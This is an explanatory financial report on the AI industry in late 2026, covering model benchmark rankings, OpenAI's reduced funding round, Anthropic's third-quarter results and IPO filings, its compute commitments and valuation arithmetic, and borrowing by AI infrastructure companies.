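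OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place, with token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found it strong in science but no better than its predecessor on the Coding Agent Index. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) adds OpenAI's caveat that the Fable result excludes nine tasks in which a fallback model was used.

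The most worrying result for Anthropic was probably that of Gemini 4 Neon, which came out on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and the public could use it at once. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives it 59 on the Coding Agent Index, compared with 58 for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Three weeks after Carbon's debut, Opus 5.5 therefore no longer led Google in coding. Neon also cost less, at $6.86 per coding task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

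Comparing Neon's 59 with Opus 5.5's original 62 would lead to the opposite conclusion, because Artificial Analysis had restated some scores in the meantime. On the Coding Agent Index, Opus 5.5 fell from 62 to 58 and Carbon from 59 to 55. On the Intelligence Index, both models gained a point, probably because an update to version 5 changed how AA-Briefcase results are calculated. The gap between the two models stayed the same on both indexes.

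### A short technical lead and the price of the shares

Anthropic's earlier leads had also been short, but it had often replaced one top model with another of its own. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in June, although the model was unavailable at the time, and Claude Opus 5 first in August. Claude Fable 5.1 was first at the start of September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had warned in June that Anthropic's lead over its competitors "could be fleeting", since Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. A company that has to replace its best model every month or two has little time to earn back the cost of each before paying for the next.

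Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This goes further than the usual warning that rivals may do better. If so, Anthropic cannot protect its profits by spending less on research and developing new models more slowly, even if Google's prices reduce what it earns from its current models.

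No investor or analyst appears to have publicly tied Carbon's ranking to Anthropic's valuation, so the link is an inference. Investors had already lowered their expectations by mid-October, about two weeks before Carbon's result, so Carbon can't explain that earlier change. Alphabet's own shares fell steeply the day after Carbon took first place. Pejic treats Google as Anthropic's main rival, but he bases this on access to capital and customers, and he thinks more money usually buys better models.

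## OpenAI's smaller funding round

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, was selling shares privately while Anthropic prepared for its IPO. In late September, OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By 6 November, it had received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The two companies approach many of the same investors, so the shortfall raised the question of how much money would be available for Anthropic's IPO.

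### How the round shrank

*OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, gives the original target and describes the sale as a bridge round, meant to fund OpenAI until it could hold an IPO. Bloomberg had earlier reported talks at $1.2 trillion, so OpenAI raised its asking price before lowering it. One person told Bloomberg that investors were driving the round because OpenAI's revenue was growing strongly.

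OpenAI first lowered the valuation for its funding round. On 22 October, CNBC reported that the company was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg put the cut at $150 billion, and the Financial Times, citing documents, reported that some investors had objected to the higher valuation. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) adds that OpenAI wanted investors to sign by the end of the following week.

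When that deadline arrived, OpenAI also cut the amount it was seeking. The Financial Times reported on 30 October that the new target was about $20 billion, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had raised less than half of the original $30 billion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net, reports that CNBC confirmed the new target a day later and that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion. Investors wired that money on 6 November, according to Bloomberg's sources. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, writes that up to $9 billion more could follow.

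Much of the money seems to have come from investors in the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX. They planned to put in several billion dollars, according to *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The Japanese group SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing only hundreds of millions, although CNBC had named Coatue as a leader of the round. As part of the deal, Dina reports, OpenAI would get an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. The Emirati investors may therefore have wanted a large data center customer as well as shares, and the $11 billion may overstate what ordinary funds would have paid.

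### Valuation before and after the new money

When a company sells new shares, the cash it receives adds to its value. The pre-money valuation leaves that cash out, and the post-money valuation includes it. If investors put $20 billion into a company with a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, the company is worth $1.27 trillion afterwards and they own 1.57% of it. If $1.25 trillion is instead the post-money valuation, they own 1.6%.

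Reports disagree about whether OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. CNBC reported that it doesn't, whereas *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, a HedgeCo.Net article, says the Financial Times gave it as a post-money figure. CNBC's version is very probably right. The original $1.4 trillion valuation excluded the new money, so the $150 billion cut reported by Bloomberg is a like-for-like comparison only if the $1.25 trillion excludes it too. The HedgeCo.Net article is also a secondhand account of the Financial Times report. The difference is small either way, because the round would raise at most $20 billion.

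| Round or plan | Pre-money valuation | New money | Post-money valuation | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, completed | $730 billion | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Late September, planned | $1,400 billion | $30 billion | $1,430 billion | 2.1% |
| 22 October, planned | $1,250 billion | $30 billion | $1,280 billion | 2.3% |
| 30 October, planned | $1,250 billion | $20 billion | $1,270 billion | 1.6% |
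| 6 November, received | $1,250 billion | $11 billion | $1,261 billion | 0.9% |

OpenAI's valuation rose 47% between the March round and this one, from $852 billion post-money to $1.25 trillion pre-money. These are the right figures to compare because both cover the shares that existed between the two rounds. An investor who bought in March had a gain of roughly 47% on paper, or a little less if OpenAI had issued shares to employees in the meantime. Comparing the two pre-money valuations gives 71%, which is too high because it counts the $122 billion that investors paid in March as a gain.

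OpenAI's price went up, but it received less than a tenth of what it had raised in March. A private company sets its price and then finds out how much investors will buy, whereas on a stock exchange the price falls until there are enough buyers. After 22 October OpenAI kept its valuation at $1.25 trillion and accepted less money. Investors bought 0.9% of the company at that price, and OpenAI might have needed a much lower one to sell all the shares it wanted to.

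### Why investors held back

The Financial Times gave the most direct explanation on 30 October, when it reported that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares sold off. If a fund manager can buy shares in a cloud company for 15% less than a month ago, OpenAI looks more expensive at an unchanged $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's shares are also harder to sell if the market keeps falling. The timing fits this explanation, since OpenAI was close to $30 billion on 22 October and cut its target by a third eight days later.

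Investors were also worried about spending, both across the industry and at OpenAI. Deutscher cites a July report by The Information that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-center commitments. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) notes that this is more than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding. At that rate, $11 billion covers less than two and a half months of losses. The cash would probably last somewhat longer, because operating losses usually include non-cash costs such as shares given to employees.

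OpenAI's revenue figures made some investors more suspicious. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had ended the third quarter with $50 billion in net annualized revenue. According to Landymore, that was nearly $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. Some of the gap may come from counting sales through partners net instead of gross. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times annualized revenue of $70 billion, but 28 times revenue of $50 billion. The cut to $1.25 trillion lowered the multiple only to 25, which was still higher than the earlier revenue figure had implied.

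A third explanation is that investors were keeping money for Anthropic. On 21 October, *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars* (Kitson, 2026) summarized a Reuters report that OpenAI wanted to secure its investors before Anthropic's IPO, then expected in mid-November. Reuters attributed this to the overlap between the two companies' investors. The report is good evidence that OpenAI was worried about the competition, but weaker evidence that investors held money back.

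It mattered a great deal to Anthropic which explanation was right. Suppose a fund had planned to put $1 billion into each company but gave OpenAI only $200 million. If it preferred Anthropic and kept its total budget unchanged, it would have $1.8 billion for the IPO, $800 million more than planned. If falling shares had led it to halve its total AI budget to $1 billion, it would have only $800 million for the IPO, $200 million less than planned.

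Concern about spending across the industry would also have been bad for Anthropic, which has large computing contracts it cannot cancel. Doubts about OpenAI in particular could have helped Anthropic. Its operating loss for the whole first half was $693 million, and investors could check its revenue in a public filing.

Anthropic's IPO partly tests these explanations. Less than two weeks after OpenAI received its $11 billion, Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range and went on to raise more than $80 billion. That would have been very hard if investors had turned against AI developers in general. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". But Anthropic had accepted a valuation well below the $2 trillion its bankers once hoped for, and buyers of its shares could resell them on an exchange. Investors probably still had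 plenty of money for AI, but wanted a lower price and trusted OpenAI's finances less than Anthropic's.

### The delay of OpenAI's own IPO

OpenAI needed a bridge round because it had put off its IPO. It had filed confidentially in June, the same month as Anthropic. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027. She said Anthropic might list as early as September, but "That's OK, we are running our own race" (Tangermann, 2026, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*).

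Chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO, citing safety. He told Bloomberg TV on 29 September that OpenAI was adjusting to a new level of AI capability and wanted to make some decisions without the pressure of being a newly public company. OpenAI made one costly decision of this kind that week, withholding its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed the company's internal safety standards.

The delay may have suited OpenAI financially too. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A prospectus published in the autumn would have drawn attention to the slowdown, while one published in 2027 can also show the recovery.

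The delay of OpenAI's IPO helped Anthropic, which did not have to compete with it in November. But the delay also meant that OpenAI was asking private investors for money while Anthropic was preparing its offering.

### The round in early December

The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI was struggling to complete the round. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the total was still about $11 billion, even though the company had given investors more time. One financial adviser said that no wealthy client was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. OpenAI had planned to sell some of the shares to wealthy individuals at the same $1.25 trillion valuation, so their lack of interest was a particular problem.

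*OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) is about the cut from 30 October, although some coverage the next day gave the impression that OpenAI had just cut its target again. The article's newer details, from the Financial Times, are the $13.5 billion operating loss, a plan to list in the first half of 2027, and complaints from investors. Some backers were annoyed that OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them.

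Kitson also makes two mistakes. He says OpenAI postponed its listing because of Anthropic's IPO, but Friar had told employees about the 2027 plan three months before that IPO. He then says OpenAI's quarterly loss was larger than Anthropic's total losses since its founding. That is true only of operating losses, because Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 alone was $80.7 billion.

OpenAI answered its critics by saying that its annualized revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter and that its number of business customers had doubled. It expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. Its $1.25 trillion valuation was about 36 times the 2026 figure and 12 times the 2027 figure, so the price looked much more reasonable to investors who believed the 2027 forecast. After the confusion over annualized revenue, fewer investors were likely to take such a forecast on trust.

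The Financial Times still thought it too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). But some analysts warned that OpenAI might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the market improved. At $1.1 trillion, for example, November's investors would have a paper loss of about 12%, while March's would still have a gain of about 29%.

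## Anthropic's third-quarter results and the arithmetic of its valuation

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic reported the figures on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed one week after the original prospectus. The cover still left the number of shares and the price range blank, so investors had to work out for themselves what slower growth and higher costs meant for a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

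### Slower growth

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts the 47% growth with about 144% in the second quarter. The first-quarter costs and operating result in this table are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
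| Revenue added since the previous quarter | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure expense | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Much of the slowdown comes from Anthropic's larger revenue base. If Anthropic had added $6.8 billion again, as it did in the previous quarter, its growth rate would still have dropped to 59%. The rate fell further, to 47%, because Anthropic added less than that. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the filing, notes that this was the first quarter on record in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before.

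Anthropic estimates that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52%, so lower prices explain only part of the slowdown. A shortage of computing power may explain some of the rest. Anthropic was paying extra for capacity at short notice, which suggests that customers wanted more than it could supply.

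### The October run rate

On 10 November Anthropic filed a second amendment, which put its annualized revenue at about $81 billion as of 31 October. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times one month's subscription fees. An extra $100 million in usage fees over those four weeks therefore adds $1.3 billion to annualized revenue.

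Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, so it rose 14% in October. It had been $65 billion at the end of July, so it grew only about 4.5% a month in August and September. One month of faster growth isn't enough to show which pace will last, and three months at October's pace would raise the run rate by 48%, compared with 14% at the earlier pace.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic will take in $193.6 billion over the next four quarters if revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate, but only $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing as sharply as it just did, to about a third of the previous quarter's rate each time. The lower estimate looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic would take in about that much in a year even if it stopped growing on 31 October.

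The run rate is still weaker evidence than reported revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that it comes from internal data no outsider has verified. It can also include payments from customers who Anthropic later finds are breaking its rules. Anthropic estimates that such customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, and the same share of $81 billion would be $4 billion to $6 billion.

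### Why the operating profit disappeared

Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Anthropic gives two main reasons, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches its employees' charitable donations.

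Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term computing matters more for the valuation because Anthropic may need it again. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much extra it paid for this computing, but a premium of 13% over long-term prices would account for the whole operating loss, and one of about 52% would account for the entire fall in revenue per dollar of computing, from $2.08 to $1.72.

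Adjusted operating income, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges, rose slightly to $2.463 billion. As a share of revenue, it fell from 19% to 15%, a drop Anthropic also attributes mainly to the short-term computing.

Anthropic doesn't name the seller. Cape Fear Advisors points out that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX $5.028 billion in the third quarter. This suggests that SpaceX is the seller, though neither company has confirmed it. At full delivery, the SpaceX contracts would cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's total computing bill in the third quarter. If these contracts are the expensive ones, margins could get worse before they improve.

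Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with Anthropic Direct, its name for chips it leases in data centers that only it uses. It reserves the buildings and power early and commits to the chips later, when it has a clearer idea of what it needs.

### The net loss and the cash

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, including a $21.9 billion non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar instruments, like the one in the first half. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, including $94 billion of these charges.

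The cash figures are much better. The research firm Sacra lists $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at 30 September, a total of $131.9 billion. Anthropic could also borrow $14.8 billion under a credit line, which brings its liquidity to the $146.6 billion that Nolan reports. Despite the operating loss, operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over nine months, about $2.7 billion of it in the third quarter.

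### What the $895 billion buys

The October prospectus left the total of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments blank. The S-1/A listed it as about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the slightly higher figures in the second amendment.

| When the money falls due | 2 November filing | 10 November filing |
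|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months of 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion |
| By the end of 2030, including the first 12 months | $447.5 billion | $451.6 billion |
| Almost all between 2031 and 2045 | $447.9 billion | $449.3 billion |
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion |

The largest known commitments are cloud contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver. Other contracts cover leased chips and data center space.

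The $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under computing contracts that don't fix a dollar amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). With those contracts included, Anthropic plans to spend more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic has limited freedom to cancel these commitments. About $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that either include termination rights or depend on unmet conditions. Many of those conditions are outside Anthropic's control, such as whether a supplier can obtain financing, a building or a permit. Anthropic's $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic would then avoid the payment but lose the computing power.

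The other $682 billion is far more than the $441 billion that Tully's count of non-cancellable contracts had implied a week earlier. Anthropic may still be able to avoid paying some of it, because the $213.8 billion may exclude commitments whose termination rights begin later. Cape Fear Advisors reports that either side can end the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods end in January and March 2027.

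Little of this flexibility applies in the first year, when only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due is conditional or terminable. Anthropic could cover that year's payments from the cash it already holds. The later years are harder, because scheduled payments average about $116 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. To maintain the third quarter's $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing at that level of spending, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, almost two and a half times its October run rate.

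### Revenue multiples and the profit each valuation needs

A revenue multiple is the valuation divided by yearly revenue. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $67.8 billion, a cautious estimate for a growing company because it leaves out everything since September. The October run rate of $81 billion is more current but less reliable.

A price-to-earnings ratio compares a company's value with its yearly profit. In August, *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) used the average ratios of Nasdaq 100 companies to estimate the profit Anthropic would need at a $2 trillion valuation. Those companies traded at about 34 times their past year's profit and 25 times their expected profit for the next year. This table applies the same method to three valuations.

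| Valuation | Multiple of third-quarter revenue times four | Multiple of October run rate | Profit needed over the past year | Profit needed over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 14.7 | 12.3 | $29 billion | $40 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 22.1 | 18.5 | $44 billion | $60 billion |
| $2 trillion | 29.5 | 24.7 | $59 billion | $80 billion |

The ratios predate the autumn sell-off, in which the Nasdaq 100 had lost 9.1% by the end of October. If the ratios fell by the same percentage, a $1.5 trillion company would need about $49 billion of past profit instead of $44 billion. Ehsan's figure of $1.02 trillion for the top of Anthropic's November price range is a basic valuation, so the fully diluted valuation was higher.

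Anthropic's profit was far below any of these levels. Annualized, its third-quarter adjusted operating income was $9.9 billion before taxes and stock-based compensation. Investors buying at $1.5 trillion were paying for future profit, so the useful question is how large the business must become to justify that price.

The revenue Anthropic would need to earn $60 billion depends on how much of it the company can keep as profit. By Gerut's figures, Apple's net profit was 27% of its revenue in its last fiscal year, Alphabet's was 33% and Nvidia's was 56%. Anthropic would need revenue of about $223 billion with Apple's margin, $183 billion with Alphabet's or $108 billion with Nvidia's. Cape Fear Advisors' faster path would bring revenue to $194 billion within a year, but the slower path doesn't reach even $108 billion.

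Investors can wait longer than a year for the profit, but it then has to be larger. An investor who buys at a $1.5 trillion valuation and wants a return of 10% a year needs the company to be worth $2 trillion after three years. At 25 times expected earnings, it would then have to earn $80 billion in the fourth year. Any new shares Anthropic issued in the meantime would raise the required earnings.

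Anthropic looks less expensive next to OpenAI. Its $1.5 trillion valuation was 18.5 times its annualized revenue, compared with 25 times for OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. But the two companies count revenue differently. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview from before the S-1 was public, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said OpenAI subtracts the 20% it shares with Microsoft, while Anthropic doesn't subtract similar payments to its partners. Cutting Anthropic's entire run rate by 20% would surely be too much, since it also sells directly, but it would raise the multiple only to about 23, still below OpenAI's.

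### Whether the growth can last

Supporters of a high valuation point first to Anthropic's growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and a small profit in the second quarter, while OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, has praised Anthropic's "unprecedented revenue growth", although Salesforce is an Anthropic investor and customer.

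Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total. Its figures also show that growth has spread beyond the largest accounts. The five biggest customers brought in about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of the year but 21% in the third quarter.

Ehsan replies that usage fees, which made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months, can fall as fast as they rose. At the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, up from $10.8 billion in June but less than one quarter's sales. High retention over the past year is good evidence that customers like the product, but it gives Anthropic little protection if their budgets tighten.

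Avery Marquez, who directs investment strategies at the fund manager Renaissance Capital, said in August that a $2 trillion valuation was "definitely jolting". She thought it would seem less crazy if Anthropic got close to an operating profit. Anthropic has roughly met that condition, since its third-quarter loss was 3% of revenue and smaller than its donation charges. Marquez also told Gerut that investors had not yet agreed on which measures make sense for a company like Anthropic.

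### Whether the computing contracts are a strength

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how quickly Anthropic's finances improved. Computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its revenue a year later, because revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had ordered in advance. The share rose to 58% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 150% in the same quarter of 2025.

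Kahn sees the same contracts as a danger, because Anthropic must pay its suppliers even if its customers leave. Suppose a company owes $60 billion a year for computing and has revenue of $100 billion, which leaves $40 billion for everything else. A 20% rise in revenue would increase that remainder to $60 billion, and a 20% fall would reduce it to $20 billion. Fixed costs helped Anthropic while it was growing faster than planned, but they would hurt it just as much if it grew more slowly than planned.

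Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered this objection at a conference in December 2025. He said a company with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, and one with too much may be unable to pay for it. Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, and he put the chance of demand turning out worse at about one in ten. The rule is sensible, but outsiders can't check the forecast behind it, and Anthropic has signed large contracts since then.

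The third-quarter results partly support Amodei. Anthropic's earlier forecasts were too low, so it ordered too little long-term capacity and had to buy more at short notice, which contributed to its loss. But its new commitments are many times larger than its old bills, and it made them as its growth was slowing. Its forecasts for 2028 aren't necessarily cautious just because its 2025 forecast was.

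The capacity may also arrive late. Rolfes thinks Anthropic has some protection because it buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. But if data centers are delayed, he says, Anthropic would have to limit usage, turn away new customers or buy more expensive computing elsewhere. Cape Fear Advisors adds that SpaceX could end its contracts months before most of the conditional capacity is due.

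### Whether cheaper models will take the profit

Rolfes estimated Anthropic's margin at 44% and said it had to reach 70% to justify a $2 trillion valuation. He also cited projected 2028 revenue of up to $200 billion. At $200 billion, the difference between the two margins is $52 billion a year, which is most of the profit needed to justify even a $1.5 trillion valuation.

His estimate depends on which costs count. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic only $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which would give a margin of about 85%. Counting all computing, including the development of new models, lowers the margin to 45% in the first half and 42% in the third quarter. Anthropic could therefore be very profitable if it spent much less on research, but its models would soon fall behind.

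Anthropic faces price pressure from both competitors and customers. Rolfes points to Nvidia, which reportedly plans to offer cheap open models because its main aim is to sell more chips. Sacra gives two examples of customers using alternatives. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Both examples are small next to Anthropic's revenue, but they show that software companies can switch when a supplier is expensive or becomes a rival.

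Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, whose fund owns OpenAI shares, doubts that customers could switch all at once. He told Gerut that no AI developer has enough computing power to serve everyone who might want to move. This shortage protects Anthropic, but it will do so less once the data centers the industry has ordered are running.

Cheaper tokens can also lead customers to use many more of them. In the third quarter, growth in usage more than offset the $600 million effect of lower prices and discounts. Anthropic cut prices again in November. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, so customers who switch must use 25% more tokens for Anthropic to earn the same revenue from them.

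## Borrowing to build AI and the caution of bond buyers

By 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, companies had raised more than $300 billion for AI that year by selling investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies judge to have a low risk of default. That was nearly three times the total for all of 2025. Lenders kept buying the bonds of the largest technology companies through the autumn but demanded much higher interest from weaker borrowers. This affects Anthropic because it gets most of its computing from suppliers that build with borrowed money.

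### Who borrowed, and how much

The $300 billion figure covers AI-related financing in high-grade debt markets worldwide. 金融界's *AI投资热潮引爆企业融资需求 美国投资级债券发行规模突破1.75万亿美元* (2026) and 第一财经's *美国投资级债券发行规模势创年度纪录 AI支出激增推动企业加大举债* (2026) both report this figure and say that American high-grade bond sales of all kinds had reached about $1.76 trillion, just above the full-year record from 2020, when companies borrowed heavily to get through the pandemic. Nine American bond sales in 2026 had raised $25 billion or more each. Eight were by technology companies, and the other was by Skydance, to pay for an acquisition.

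董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* summarizes a larger count that Bloomberg published on 29 October. Cloud companies and data-center developers had sold almost $368 billion of bonds, including junk bonds, which agencies rate below high grade. That was more than six times as much as a year earlier. The two comparisons with 2025 differ because the first uses the whole year and the second only its first ten months, and technology companies did much of that year's borrowing in the last two months.

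Broader counts of AI-related debt are much higher. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that estimate alongside a Federal Reserve measure above $680 billion, which includes some bonds that companies sell only to large institutions. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets.

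Amazon was the largest corporate borrower in the United States, followed by Alphabet. By the end of November, Amazon had sold about $63 billion of bonds, Alphabet $45 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026). Bloomberg ranked Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, ahead of France and Britain. Both countries borrow several times as much as Amazon each year, so the ranking probably leaves out bonds that governments sell at auction.

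These companies are borrowing because they spend more than they take in. In the third quarter, Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in cash, but it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Moltzen's figures for Oracle also imply a shortfall, of about $5.4 billion.

Some of the new bonds last far longer than any AI chip. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI's debt bill* that Meta has sold bonds that run until 2065 and Alphabet a bond that runs for 100 years. Their buyers are relying on the two companies' advertising businesses, since the chips will be worthless decades before the repayment date. Long bonds, like distant profits, also lose more value when interest rates rise. If the market rate rose from 6% to 7%, a 39-year bond paying 6% would lose about 13% of its value, while a five-year bond paying the same rate would lose about 4%.

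### How bond buyers show doubt

A spread is the extra yield a bond pays over a government bond of the same length. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the government pays 5% and a company pays 5.7%, the company's spread is 70 basis points.

When lenders become nervous about a company, they sell its bonds, and the yield rises as the price falls. A five-year bond that pays $10 a year and returns $100 at the end yields 10% for a buyer who pays $100 and 15% for one who pays $83. The company's payments on that bond stay the same, but to borrow again, it has to offer new lenders about 15%.

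Investors can also buy a credit default swap, which works like insurance. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. BNN Bloomberg's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026), a Reuters explainer, reported in mid-October that the cost of insuring American technology debt had reached record levels. Demand had risen even for swaps on the debt of Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. No company whose swap price had recently risen had defaulted or signaled that it might.

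A third sign of doubt is harder to see in prices. Many funds limit how much they may lend to one company or industry. Suppose a $10 billion fund may put at most 3% of its money into any one borrower. Once it holds $300 million of Amazon's bonds, it can't buy more, however safe its managers think Amazon is. As more funds reach their limits for a company, it has to offer a higher yield to attract other buyers. Baird-Remba (2026) reported in *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* on 9 October that credit strategists saw a strain on investors' portfolios, because the AI bond sales would continue for years and often came with little warning.

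### Which borrowers worried lenders

*The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reported that worry about AI borrowing returned in September with Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers. By mid-October the worry centered on CoreWeave, which rents out data-center capacity. Its bond yield passed 15% during the share sell-off.

| Borrower | Date | Measure | Level |
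|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | July | Bond yield | 10% |
| CoreWeave | 14 October | Bond yield | Above 15% |
| Data-center developers with high-grade ratings | Late October | Highest bond yield | 7.2% |
| CoreWeave | 5 November | Five-year default swap | 1,267.9 basis points, a record |
| Intel | 5 November | Five-year default swap | 149.7 basis points, a record |
| High-grade companies in general | 30 November | Spread | About 70 basis points |

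Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt with swaps cost about $1.27 million a year, and insuring the same amount of Intel's debt cost about $150,000. The swap prices behind these figures come from Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

A swap price implies a probability of default. Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40% of their money, so the seller of a swap loses 60 cents per dollar in a default. The seller breaks even on a premium of 12.68 cents a year if the yearly default rate is about 12.68 / 60, or 21%. The probability of a default within five years is then 1 − e^(−5 × 0.211), or about 65%. The same calculation gives about 12% for Intel.

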